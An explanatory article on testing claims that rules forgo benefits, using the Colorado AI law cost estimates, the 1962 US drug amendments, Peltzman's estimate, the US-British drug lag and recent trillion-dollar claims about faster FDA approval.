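# Did regulation cost us the benefits of AI? How to test claims that rules blocked or delayed something good

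## What a claim of forgone benefit says, and how it can be tested

The forgone benefit of a rule is the good people would have had if the rule had not kept a useful product off the market or delayed it. Economists would call this an opportunity cost, the value of whatever someone gives up by choosing one course over another. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company may sell it in the United States, have argued for decades that patients die because approvals are slow. Opponents of bills on artificial intelligence now make the same argument, often warning that a bill will block cures or destroy jobs.

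A claim of forgone benefit compares the world as it is with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule, all else being equal. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so people who make or dispute the claim have to infer it from what they can observe, and some of these inferences are much better than others.

*Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), by Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, is a good example of the claim in its most general form. Levine argued that in the short run people pay to administer an AI law and lose some output, and in the long run they lose the products and projects that never appear. The paper includes a warning that impulsive state laws "may obstruct a life-saving therapeutic" or an early warning of a natural disaster. This is a reasonable caution to legislators, but it can't be checked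 because it doesn't specify a law, drug or date. A checkable version, which Levine did not offer, would estimate how much sooner a particular drug would have reached patients without a particular state law (two years, for example), how many patients would have taken it, and how much each would have gained.

A second claim comes closer. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, a report for the free-enterprise research group Common Sense Institute, projected that in 2030 the state would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output with the law than without it. That counterfactual is precise, but whether the numbers are well supported depends on how the economists produced them.

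### The causal chain and its formula

A claim of forgone benefit needs every link of a causal chain to hold: the rule delayed or blocked a product, people would have used the product, and the use would have helped them. As a formula:

*forgone benefit = P × T × N × b × (1 − s)*

Here *P* is the probability that the rule caused the delay, *T* the time lost, *N* the number of people affected, and *b* the benefit per person per unit of time. The share of the loss that people recover by substitution, that is, by using something else or getting round the rule, is *s*. The net estimate is the forgone benefit minus the harm that the rule prevented.

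The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a heart monitor arrives two years late, 100,000 people would have worn it, and it cuts each wearer's risk of death by one in 1,000 a year. If there is an even chance that the rule caused the delay, and older devices provide 40 percent of the benefit, the forgone benefit is 0.5 × 2 × 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 60 lives. Leaving out the first and last factors would give 200. If the rule also prevented 40 deaths from faulty monitors, the net estimate is 20 lives lost.

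Errors in the factors multiply. An advocate who doubles the true time, number of people and benefit gets an answer eight times too large. If any factor is zero, the forgone benefit is zero.

*P* is the easiest factor to take for granted. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a Brookings Institution article, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) pointed out that most start-ups fail because they run short of money, misjudge the market or have inexperienced leaders. An AI company that closes in a regulated state has therefore probably closed for some other reason than the regulation. Similarly, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article on the AI race between states, points out that the case for dropping oversight to win a race assumes that licensing, safety testing and disclosure slow developers enough to matter, and that this assumption needs its own evidence.

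The time lost is a simple quantity for a delayed product, but it has no natural end for a product that never appears. The analyst then has to decide when a rival would have filled the gap or when the legislature would have changed the rule, and that choice can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Substitution complicates the case against AI regulation. A Cato Institute essay argues that holding back AI can itself do harm, for example by slowing self-driving cars and healthcare tools. It also argues that regulation could hardly stop people from downloading and using free open-source AI. If so, *s* is close to one for anything a downloadable model can do, and the forgone benefit is small. The two arguments are compatible only for products that nobody can download, such as driverless cars, which need roads and permits, and diagnostic tools that hospitals won't use without clearance.

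*When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli, 2023) defines an error in public health as an act or omission whose results are substantially worse than those of an alternative that officials could have chosen. By that standard, a claim about what would have happened "without the rule" should often compare the rule with a lighter one. Colorado eventually adopted a lighter rule when the governor signed a replacement for its 2024 AI law on May 14, 2026. According to a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, keeps notices to consumers, and divides liability for discrimination between the company that built a system and the company that used it. Goodwin expects that liability to push many companies into the same testing and governance that the legislature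 stopped requiring. If so, some of the cost that critics attributed to the 2024 law would exist under the lighter rule too, and does not belong in the estimate.

### Two errors, and who can see them

A regulator can err by allowing a harmful product or by blocking a good one. Statisticians call such mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but writers on drug approval disagree about which is which, so plain descriptions are safer.

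Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In a standard drug trial, patients receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment, and the drug passes if the difference between the groups exceeds a threshold. By convention, the threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects and the harm of rejecting an effective one. They then calculated the trial size and threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients. At that threshold, an ineffective drug's chance of passing was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the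 conventional threshold was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo called criticism of regulators that ignores the burden of disease "uninformed and vacuous", and the same objection applies to any claim that regulators in general are too cautious.

Critics of the FDA argue that officials lean towards blocking drugs because the victims of a bad approval are easier to see than the victims of a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, says that when an approved drug harms a child, reporters film the hospital bed and Congress holds hearings. When a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents may never learn that the drug existed. The page quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready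 to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. One anecdote from a critic is weak evidence about an agency, but *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) reaches a similar view: the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, and the wish to avoid blame makes this worse. The exception that critics mention, AIDS patients, also fits this explanation. They knew that experimental drugs existed, organised, and put the FDA under real pressure.

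This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it covers only half of what a refusal hides.

| | The product would help | The product would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator allows it | Users gain, and their records show it | Victims are identifiable, and doctors and courts can trace the cause |
| Regulator blocks it | People lose a benefit they may never hear of | People escape a harm they may never hear of |

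The people in both cells of the bottom row are invisible because nobody used the product. People who work on disease prevention face a similar problem, since the harms they prevent go unseen. *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (Fineberg, 2013) lists the invisibility of success among the obstacles to prevention, along with the weak emotional pull of lives that exist only as statistics. In a later lecture, Fineberg said, "We count what occurs, not what does not" (The Epidemiology Monitor, 2014). Likewise, a person whom a faulty hiring system would have rejected, had a law not kept it off the market, won't know to thank the legislators who passed it. The invisibility of the victims of delay is therefore a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't show whether they outnumber the people whom the rule spared.

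People may also weigh the two groups differently. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a death that a drug prevents a weight of 1 and a death that it causes a weight of *w*. Many people implicitly set *w* above 1, because doing harm seems worse to them than failing to help. The net estimate defined above sets *w* at 1. In the heart monitor example, with 60 lives forgone and 40 deaths prevented, the rule would break even for someone who set *w* at 1.5, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the rule.

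### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest evidence is a comparison of an outcome in the years before and after the rule. It shows that the outcome changed, but it cannot separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as a shift in interest rates or a new competitor.

Comparisons between countries let people see a product in use where the rule doesn't exist. They are strongest when the same company launches the same product in both places on different dates, and weak when they cover whole economies. Levine cited the gap between America and Europe as evidence of the effects of cautious regulation. The seven largest US technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 US start-ups attracted 165 percent more venture capital. Vinals Musquera and Brennen answered that the simple comparison misleads because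 Europe also has fragmented legal systems and smaller venture capital markets. Their answer is more convincing, because America's lead in technology was already large before the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, so the GDPR cannot explain most of it.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group under a rule with the change over the same period in a similar group without it. Suppose technology employment in Colorado fell 3 percent in the two years after the AI law passed, and fell 2 percent in similar states that had no such law. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the law, while difference-in-differences would attribute only 1 percentage point to it. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which analysts can partly check by looking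 at earlier years. It also assumes that the rule did not affect the comparison group. If Colorado firms moved to Utah, one of the comparison states, to escape the law, Utah's gain would increase the estimated loss, even though the country as a whole had lost no jobs and customers could still buy the product.

An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing the cause under study, so analysts can use it to estimate that cause's effect without an experiment. For example, an agency might assign applications by rota to reviewers, some of whom work more slowly than others. Patients do not choose the reviewer. If products with slow reviewers arrive six months later, and 3 more patients per 10,000 die over the period, the implied effect of delay is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 extra deaths per 10,000 patients for each month. This estimate assumes that the choice of reviewer affects deaths only through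 delay, which analysts can defend but never fully test. If the slow reviewers are also more careful and catch more dangerous products, the choice of reviewer also affects deaths in another way, and the estimate is wrong.

Most studies of innovation measure an early link in the chain. Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe problems with the usual proxies: research spending can include compliance costs, patent counts vary by industry, and samples of surviving start-ups leave out those that failed. A fall in venture capital is evidence that investors changed their behaviour, but several more links must be established to show that anyone lost a treatment or a service.

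In a simulation, an analyst uses an economic model to calculate what would follow from a set of assumptions. The Colorado estimate is an example that shows the method's limits. Young and colleagues assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance, housing and healthcare. From that assumption, a commercial model of the regional economy calculated a loss of about 40,000 jobs. The researchers chose 1 percent partly because data were scarce, and described it as highly conservative. They did not measure whether the law would raise costs by 1 percent, a tenth of that, or more.

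Young and colleagues' estimates for AI developers depend heavily on the input. Using a 17 percent fall in deals, from a study of European venture capital after the GDPR, they obtained 328 fewer jobs in 2030. Using the same study's figure for the fall in money raised per deal, about 40 percent, they obtained 764. When they assumed that the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth would shrink by 40 percent, they obtained 30,359, more than 90 times the lowest estimate for the same law with the same model. For the cost to employers' human resources departments, they started from what companies spend on the relevant technology and obtained 1,480 fewer jobs.

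Other publications repeated the larger numbers without the assumptions behind them. The Colorado Chamber (2026) published an article citing "one estimate" of 30,000 jobs at risk by 2030. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that the institute "projects" a 1 percent decline in productivity as a result of the law, and calculated that the same decline nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs. *Unintended Costs* assumes the 1 percent decline, using a figure from a study of Florida, and models what would follow. In that scenario, employment in Colorado rises in the early years because less productive firms need more workers, so job counts are a poor measure of what people lose when they lack a useful tool.

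No one will be able to check the forecast for 2030, because the legislature replaced the law before its start date in June 2026. Most of the new version applies from January 2027. The article that the Colorado Chamber carried also claims that passing the law in 2024 helped start an exodus of technology companies. That claim can still be tested because the law did pass, and comparing Colorado with similar states up to May 2026 could show whether it fell behind.

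The remaining kind of evidence is statements by the people affected. Firms and researchers know their own reasons, which statistics don't record, but a company explaining why it withheld a product may be telling the truth or lobbying. Crenshaw and Richards cite survey results in which a third of small businesses said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. These respondents were predicting their own behavior under hypothetical rules, and they had an interest in the answer. Vinals Musquera and Brennen also warn that business surveys often have low response rates. A statement deserves more weight when the firm acts on it at its own expense, for instance by giving up sales in a large market, and then launches promptly once the rule changes.

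### Who makes these claims and who disputes them

Free-market think tanks and business associations make most of the claims that AI laws forgo benefits. But the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left group, also warned that Colorado's law could stifle growth by sending AI spending to other states, and the Democratic governor who signed it had doubts from the start. Few of these critics reject all regulation. Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urged Congress to pass light-touch rules. The critics' best argument is Levine's, about general-purpose technology. People will apply AI, like electricity, to tasks nobody has yet thought of, so a broad early rule can prevent benefits that no impact assessment would list, and the people who would have gained cannot lobby for them.

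The usual opponents are academic researchers and privacy and civil rights groups. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists what Coloradans lost in the rewrite, including a duty on companies to take care that their systems do not discriminate. The main gap in the Colorado estimates is the value of such protections. Young and colleagues acknowledged that they generally did not address the effect on consumers, so their figures count the harm the law might have prevented as zero. They estimated cost, and readers who took the result for a net estimate were mistaken. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, is unusual in stating both that strict and broad rules may deny people the benefits of AI while doing little to reduce global risk and that inaction may leave people exposed to harm.

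Vinals Musquera and Brennen also dispute the cause of the damage. They read research on the GDPR as mixed, with losses in revenue and venture funding but growing demand for privacy technology. They see more consistent evidence that firms hold back when they cannot tell what the rules will be. Makers of the first medical device in a new category, for example, spend about a third longer in US review than makers of later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish clear guidance. If Vinals Musquera and Brennen are right, part of any loss in Colorado comes from uncertainty during the two years when the legislature passed a law, tried and failed to amend it, moved its start date and then replaced it. The right comparison for that part of the loss is a stable law, strict or lenient, rather than no law.

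## The 1962 drug law and the drugs that did not appear

Economists have argued for fifty years over whether a 1962 American law kept companies from developing many medicines that would have helped patients. Nobody can list those medicines, because they never existed, so the argument has been about how to count and value them.

The law followed a disaster, mostly in other countries, in which the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in the babies of women who took it early in pregnancy. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked the application to sell it because she thought the company had not tested it adequately, and the drug never went on sale. But companies could then hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reported that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5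 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets, about 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies resulted. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

From 1938, companies had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the agency did not object within sixty days. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 made companies wait for the FDA's approval instead. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, gave the FDA power over tests on people, and limited advertising to claims that the agency had accepted. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to market one new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages to market an anesthetic in 1968.

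The new requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe and which the FDA had kept off the market under the old rules. This affects the arithmetic below, because an effectiveness test mainly prevents people from wasting money, and sometimes time they can't spare, on drugs that do nothing.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated what the amendments had cost consumers. *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (Grabowski, 1976) and *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) describe his method.

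Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning compounds that no company had marketed before. American and foreign companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. He fitted that relationship to the years 1948 to 1962, using measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors, and allowing for a delay before companies responded. Using demand figures for the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new entities a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap between 41 and 16 to the law.

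He then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new drugs cost $4 a prescription and patients buy 100 million prescriptions a year, whose value to them is spread evenly between $4 and $10. The average buyer gains $3, so consumer surplus is $300 million a year. If a law then leaves fewer new drugs to choose from, and patients buy 50 million prescriptions with values spread evenly between $4 and $7, the average gain falls to $1.50 and the surplus to $75 million. The law has cost consumers $225 million a year.

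The law could also save consumers money. If doctors had believed exaggerated claims, some of those 100 million prescriptions were worth less to the patient than their $4 price. Suppose 20 million of them were worth an average of 60 cents less. A law that stopped those purchases would save consumers a net $12 million.

Peltzman looked for this waste in changes in sales. If a new drug disappoints, doctors should prescribe less of it as they learn. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, which suggested that doctors had rarely been misled. He also checked ratings by hospitals, by panels working for state welfare agencies and by the American Medical Association. By these ratings, at most about 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective before 1962, and the share was about the same afterwards.

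| Effect on consumers | Peltzman's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because fewer new drugs appeared | $300–400 million loss |
| Money no longer wasted on ineffective new drugs | Gain of under $100 million |
| Higher prices for existing drugs, which faced fewer new rivals | $50 million loss |
| Net result | $250–350 million loss |

The net loss was about 6 percent of all drug sales. Peltzman compared it to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases and concluded that Congress should restore the pre-1962 law.

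These figures leave out safety. Peltzman treated that question separately and much more speculatively, by weighing an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major advances. For instance, he estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have killed 13,000 people. He didn't find that the amendments had yet delayed anything so important or prevented a disaster.

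The economist Milton Friedman publicized the results in *Newsweek* and, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973), suggested that perhaps the government should abolish the FDA. Senator Gaylord Nelson called hearings within weeks. As Seidman tells it, Nelson repeatedly asked Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed as on drugs for sale abroad. "Well, then you have no case at all, do you?" Nelson said. The demand was unfair, since nobody can name a drug that does not exist. The same problem comes up with phone apps that developers never built. But Nelson had found a real weakness, because Peltzman's largest number rested entirely on a forecast.

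In an earlier study in 1972, James Jondrow, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin, calculated that the benefits of the amendments to consumers clearly exceeded the costs. Jondrow and Peltzman found similar rates of ineffective drug use before 1962, and both found that higher prices cost consumers fairly little. The main difference was that Jondrow left out the value of the missing drugs, so the conclusion about whether the law did more good than harm depended on that one estimate.

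### Would the drugs have kept coming?

Grabowski thought the valuation method mattered less than the cause of the decline. If the amendments really had more than halved the rate of innovation, he wrote, almost any way of valuing drugs would show a loss.

The FDA replied that the decline began before 1962. Combinations and copies of existing drugs did fall earlier, from about 350 a year in the late 1950s to about 240 a year in 1959–62, but new chemical entities rose in Peltzman's figures, averaging 39 a year in 1951–54, 42 in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, noted that the slowdown started some months before the amendments took effect. Thalidomide became a scandal in those months, and the scandal could have changed behavior without any new law.

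Peter Temin, an MIT economist, raised this possibility in *Taking Your Medicine* (1980). Gieringer, who cites him, thought there was a good case that the decline was partly a voluntary response by drug companies to public demand for safer drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott had told the Senate in 1973 that doctors would be slower to prescribe new drugs, and companies slower to risk their names on them, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's model could not detect such a change because it included measures of demand but not of the cost or difficulty of finding drugs. Its estimate of the law's effect therefore included anything else that went wrong after 1962.

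The FDA's main alternative explanation was that researchers had used up the easy discoveries. The 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquilizers and drugs for high blood pressure, and Alexander Schmidt, the agency's commissioner, argued that further progress would have to wait for new basic science. Martin Baily tested this explanation in 1972. He used the average number of new drugs in the preceding years as a stand-in for depletion, reasoning that the more companies had found recently, the less remained. He concluded that both depletion and the law had raised the cost of a new drug. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, ran Baily's equation again with five more years of data, and the effect of depletion almost disappeared. Either depletion did not matter or the stand-in was a poor one, and it was impossible to tell which from the American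 figures alone.

Schmidt also pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply. This is good evidence that the amendments did not cause the whole decline, but two facts weaken it. Those countries tightened their own rules after thalidomide. American companies also made between 38 and 47 percent of British prescription drug sales, so if the American law reduced their discoveries, Britain would get fewer new drugs too.

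Grabowski and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They compared the United States with Britain, which had a similar drug industry and looser rules. In 1963 Britain set up a committee to review the safety of drugs before sale, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Thalidomide had also harmed people in Britain, so any general caution that followed should have been at least as strong there. For each country, they counted only the new drugs discovered in its own laboratories and divided that number by what the industry there had spent on research. This reduced the influence of American companies on the British figures.

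| New chemical entities per million dollars of research | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | about sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | about threefold |

If America would have had the same decline as Britain without the amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. This calculation applies difference-in-differences, described in the previous section, to ratios. More elaborate versions gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3, and Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the law had at least doubled the cost of a new drug. By their estimate, this was a little over a third of the total rise in cost, and the rest came from causes that also affected Britain.

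This is the best evidence on Peltzman's counterfactual. The remaining biases that Grabowski and colleagues discuss mostly lead to an underestimate of the law's effect. For example, the American law probably also raised costs for British companies, because they wanted to sell in America, but the comparison attributes that rise to other causes. A more serious worry is that the British data before 1962 cover only 1960 and 1961. If those two years were unusually good or bad, the threefold fall and the doubling are both wrong. The study also measured the cost of each drug and did not estimate how much research companies abandoned because of that cost.

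### Were the missing drugs worth having?

A law that requires proof of effectiveness should reduce the number of new drugs. If all the drugs it prevented were useless, the law worked as intended and no benefit was lost.

The FDA told the Senate in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski set out four lists of important drugs that agency officials had drawn up between 1971 and 1974. The lists differ widely. For 1959, one has 21 important drugs and another has 4. But in all four, the average for 1963–70 was lower than the average for 1950–61, by between 17 and 32 percent, or one to three important drugs a year. The FDA's own lists therefore contradict its claim. But the number of all new chemical entities fell by about 60 percent, so most of the missing drugs were ones the agency would have called minor.

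Peltzman thought such lists highly subjective and preferred to look at what doctors prescribed. Each new chemical entity captured about a tenth of 1 percent of prescriptions, both before and after the amendments. If the law had screened out mainly trivial drugs, he reasoned, the drugs that were still approved should each have captured a larger share. Mulligan adds that sales of new drugs held up no better over time after the FDA began certifying that they worked.

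How convincing this is depends on how well prescriptions measure a drug's value. Doctors choose the drugs their patients take, and in the 1960s they got much of their information from the drug companies. Nelson mentioned a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly have used it at all. Gieringer, though a critic of the FDA, made the same objection, pointing out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often been very lucrative. Sales can also understate a drug's value, since a drug for a rare disease may save everyone who takes it and still sell very little.

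The most technical criticism came from McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. As Grabowski summarizes it, they objected that Peltzman used changes in total demand to infer how individual doctors learn. If half of doctors at first prescribed too much of an unproven drug, the other half prescribed too little, and all of them later settled on the right amount, total sales would barely change. Peltzman's method would then find no waste, even though proof of effectiveness would have helped every doctor. Peltzman appeared to accept the point in principle, but replied that in practice it did not bias his central finding that the costs far exceeded the benefits.

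Gieringer tried to avoid money values by counting deaths. He estimated how much of the decline in deaths from particular diseases was due to drugs, and treated a year's delay as the loss of a year's benefit. But the share due to drugs is itself uncertain. Between 1960 and 1977 the American death rate from hypertension fell from 53.8 to 24.0 per 100,000 people, and he estimated that new drugs accounted for anywhere from 10 to 21 deaths per 100,000 of that drop. He described such figures as best guesses.

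### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, could answer Nelson's question because he looked for existing drugs that Americans could not get. The drug lag is how much later patients in one country get a new drug than patients in another. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) compared 180 drugs that had come into use in one or both countries between 1962 and 1971. By the end of the period, 82 of them were available in both countries. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Of the remaining 98 drugs, 77 were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

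The gap was widest in drugs for the heart, lungs and stomach, and almost absent for cancer drugs. *Regulation* magazine's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979) reported that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. American doctors had propranolol, a beta-blocker (a type of heart drug), but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. Wardell thought Britain had fared better because it got effective treatments sooner, and although it suffered more harm from new drugs, that harm was small compared with what older drugs were already causing.

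This evidence persuaded the FDA, although Peltzman's had not. In 1973 its officials had testified that Americans could get treatment as good as anyone's for every condition that drugs could treat. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's Bureau of Drugs, said he would modify that statement, and agreed that some of the drugs available only abroad might be more effective, safer or more convenient. His concession is more believable than the same claim from the agency's critics because it went against the agency's interest.

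A lag shows that a drug was ready and that a regulator somewhere had accepted it, so nobody has to imagine the missing product, which was the hardest part of Peltzman's problem. But it does not show what caused the delay. FDA staff told Seidman that between 1968 and 1972 a single official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market, had been able to block new cardiovascular drugs. If so, one person's judgment caused a good part of the worst gap, and the agency could fix it without changing the 1962 law. The agency began to do so by reassigning staff, and approvals followed.

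Later figures also suggest that the American requirement for proof of effectiveness did not cause the whole lag, which should otherwise have closed after Britain adopted its own requirement in 1971. *The drug lag* (1989), an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that Britain had introduced 114 drugs first and the United States 41, and that Britain's average lead had grown to about five years. Britain's advantage in drugs that only one country had was much smaller than before, at 70 to 54. Differences in how the two agencies worked must explain part of the lag. Full-time officials whose careers depended on the outcome made the decisions in America, while Britain used part-time outside experts whose careers did not.

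A lag also does not show that patients lost by it. In 1973, critics mentioned the beta-blockers practolol and oxprenolol among the drugs missing from America. Some patients with asthma or heart failure could take them when propranolol was unsafe. Seidman mentions that other side effects came to light after the drugs were in use in Britain. Practolol turned out to cause serious eye damage in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell counted practolol's absence from America as a gap, but the delay looks like luck or good judgment.

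Even a careful estimate of the harm done by a drug lag can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. Wardell's example was nitrazepam, a sleeping pill much harder to overdose on than barbiturates. Britain had it about five years before the FDA approved any drug of its class for sleep. He extrapolated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in those years. Nitrazepam had replaced about a third of such drugs in New Zealand, so he reckoned that earlier approval could have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200. Econlib, an economics website, retells this by way of Peltzman and puts the number of Americans who may have died because of the delay at more than 3,700. That figure would be right only if everyone had switched to the new drug as soon as it arrived.

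### What fifty years of argument settled

Most economists who studied the amendments concluded that the law reduced the number of new drugs. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, put the reduction at 60 percent. These findings contradict the FDA's 1973 position that the law had no effect on innovation. Peltzman's claim that the law explains the whole decline does not hold either, because the threefold fall in new drugs in Britain needs some other explanation.

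The size of the net loss is still uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. If the law doubled the cost of developing a new drug, and companies would have spent the same on research without it, about 32 new drugs a year would have appeared instead of 16. The law would then account for 16 of the 25 missing drugs that Peltzman blamed on it. Reducing his estimate of the losses in proportion, and keeping his $100 million for avoided waste, gives a net loss of about $120 million to $190 million a year, roughly half of what he reported.

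That calculation still values the missing drugs as Peltzman did. If they were worth, on average, less than about 40 percent of his estimate, the net loss disappears. The FDA's lists imply that important drugs declined between a quarter and a half as fast as all new drugs. Anyone who thinks nearly all the value lies in the important drugs will therefore find a net effect close to zero, positive or negative, while anyone who trusts prescriptions as a measure of value will find a substantial loss. Neither result counts the lives saved or lost because of stricter testing, which Peltzman could only guess at.

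Mulligan reports that presidents' economic advisers cited Peltzman's work in 1975, 1987 and 1989. Peltzman still did not get the change he wanted. Congress kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, and later reforms focused on how quickly the FDA reviews applications. People's views on the policy did not simply follow their views on the numbers. Temin, for example, had doubted that regulation caused the whole slowdown but still wanted patients to have more choice than the FDA allowed.

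An economist who worked for a government review panel in the 1970s concluded that the evidence could not support a firm judgment on whether the amendments had left consumers better or worse off. More recent data can't do much to change that, because the comparison between America and Britain worked only while Britain did not require proof of effectiveness, and Britain began requiring it in 1971.

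## Drug approval times today and the comparison with AI

The drug lag that Wardell measured in the 1970s has reversed. According to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the country's main business lobby, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug in 1992, and 70 percent of new medicines were approved abroad first. The median review now takes 12 months, or 8 for drugs with priority, and about 70 percent of new medicines are approved first in the United States. The Chamber credits a 1992 law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund its reviews. This is a before-and-after comparison, but the law funded the work that got faster, so it probably explains much of the shortening. It explains less about where companies apply first, because they also care about prices.

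FDA review is now a small part of the wait for a new drug. Schiller (2025), a former senior FDA official, told a Senate committee that companies take an average of nine years to go from the first tests in people to an application for approval. The debate about delay has therefore shifted to those nine years.

### An estimate in the trillions

Philipson (2026), in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, wrote that bringing drugs and medical devices to market a year sooner would be worth about $10 trillion, and one to six years sooner between $10 trillion and $49 trillion. Tomas Philipson, an economist, was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in President Trump's first term. His *Wall Street Journal* article draws on *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report published by Unleash Prosperity Now. Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can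 Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026) describes the publisher as its "advocacy affiliate". Philipson is a senior fellow of Unleash Prosperity, which wants the FDA to approve drugs faster.

Other accounts of the report give different ranges. Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention*, gives $4 trillion to $61 trillion for consumers and drug producers combined, as the gain from cutting FDA review by one to six years. Review takes one year, so most of a six-year cut would have to come from the trials. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* quotes Philipson as saying that most of the decade is spent on trials of effectiveness.

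Like Peltzman, Philipson values products by consumer surplus. In his example, someone who would pay $100 to brush their teeth for a year buys a $5 toothbrush. He counts this as a gain of 20 times the price, though it is 19 times after subtracting the $5. He puts the multiple for medical products at about 15, citing what he calls a substantial base of economic evidence. Americans spent about $676 billion on these products in 2024, and 15 times that is $10.1 trillion, which matches his figure for one year.

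That sum is the value of one year's use of every drug and device now on sale in the United States, but faster approval would bring forward only products that aren't on sale yet. Suppose that today's sales come equally from the past twenty years of approvals. Approving one year's new products a year sooner would then gain a twentieth of the sum, and gaining all of it would take twenty years of faster approvals. Twenty years is a made-up figure, but the sum makes sense only as a total over some such period.

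| Consumers' gain per dollar of sales | One year's use of everything on sale | One year's new products, a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $10.1 trillion | $507 billion |
| 5 | $3.4 trillion | $169 billion |
| 2 | $1.4 trillion | $68 billion |
| 1 | $0.7 trillion | $34 billion |

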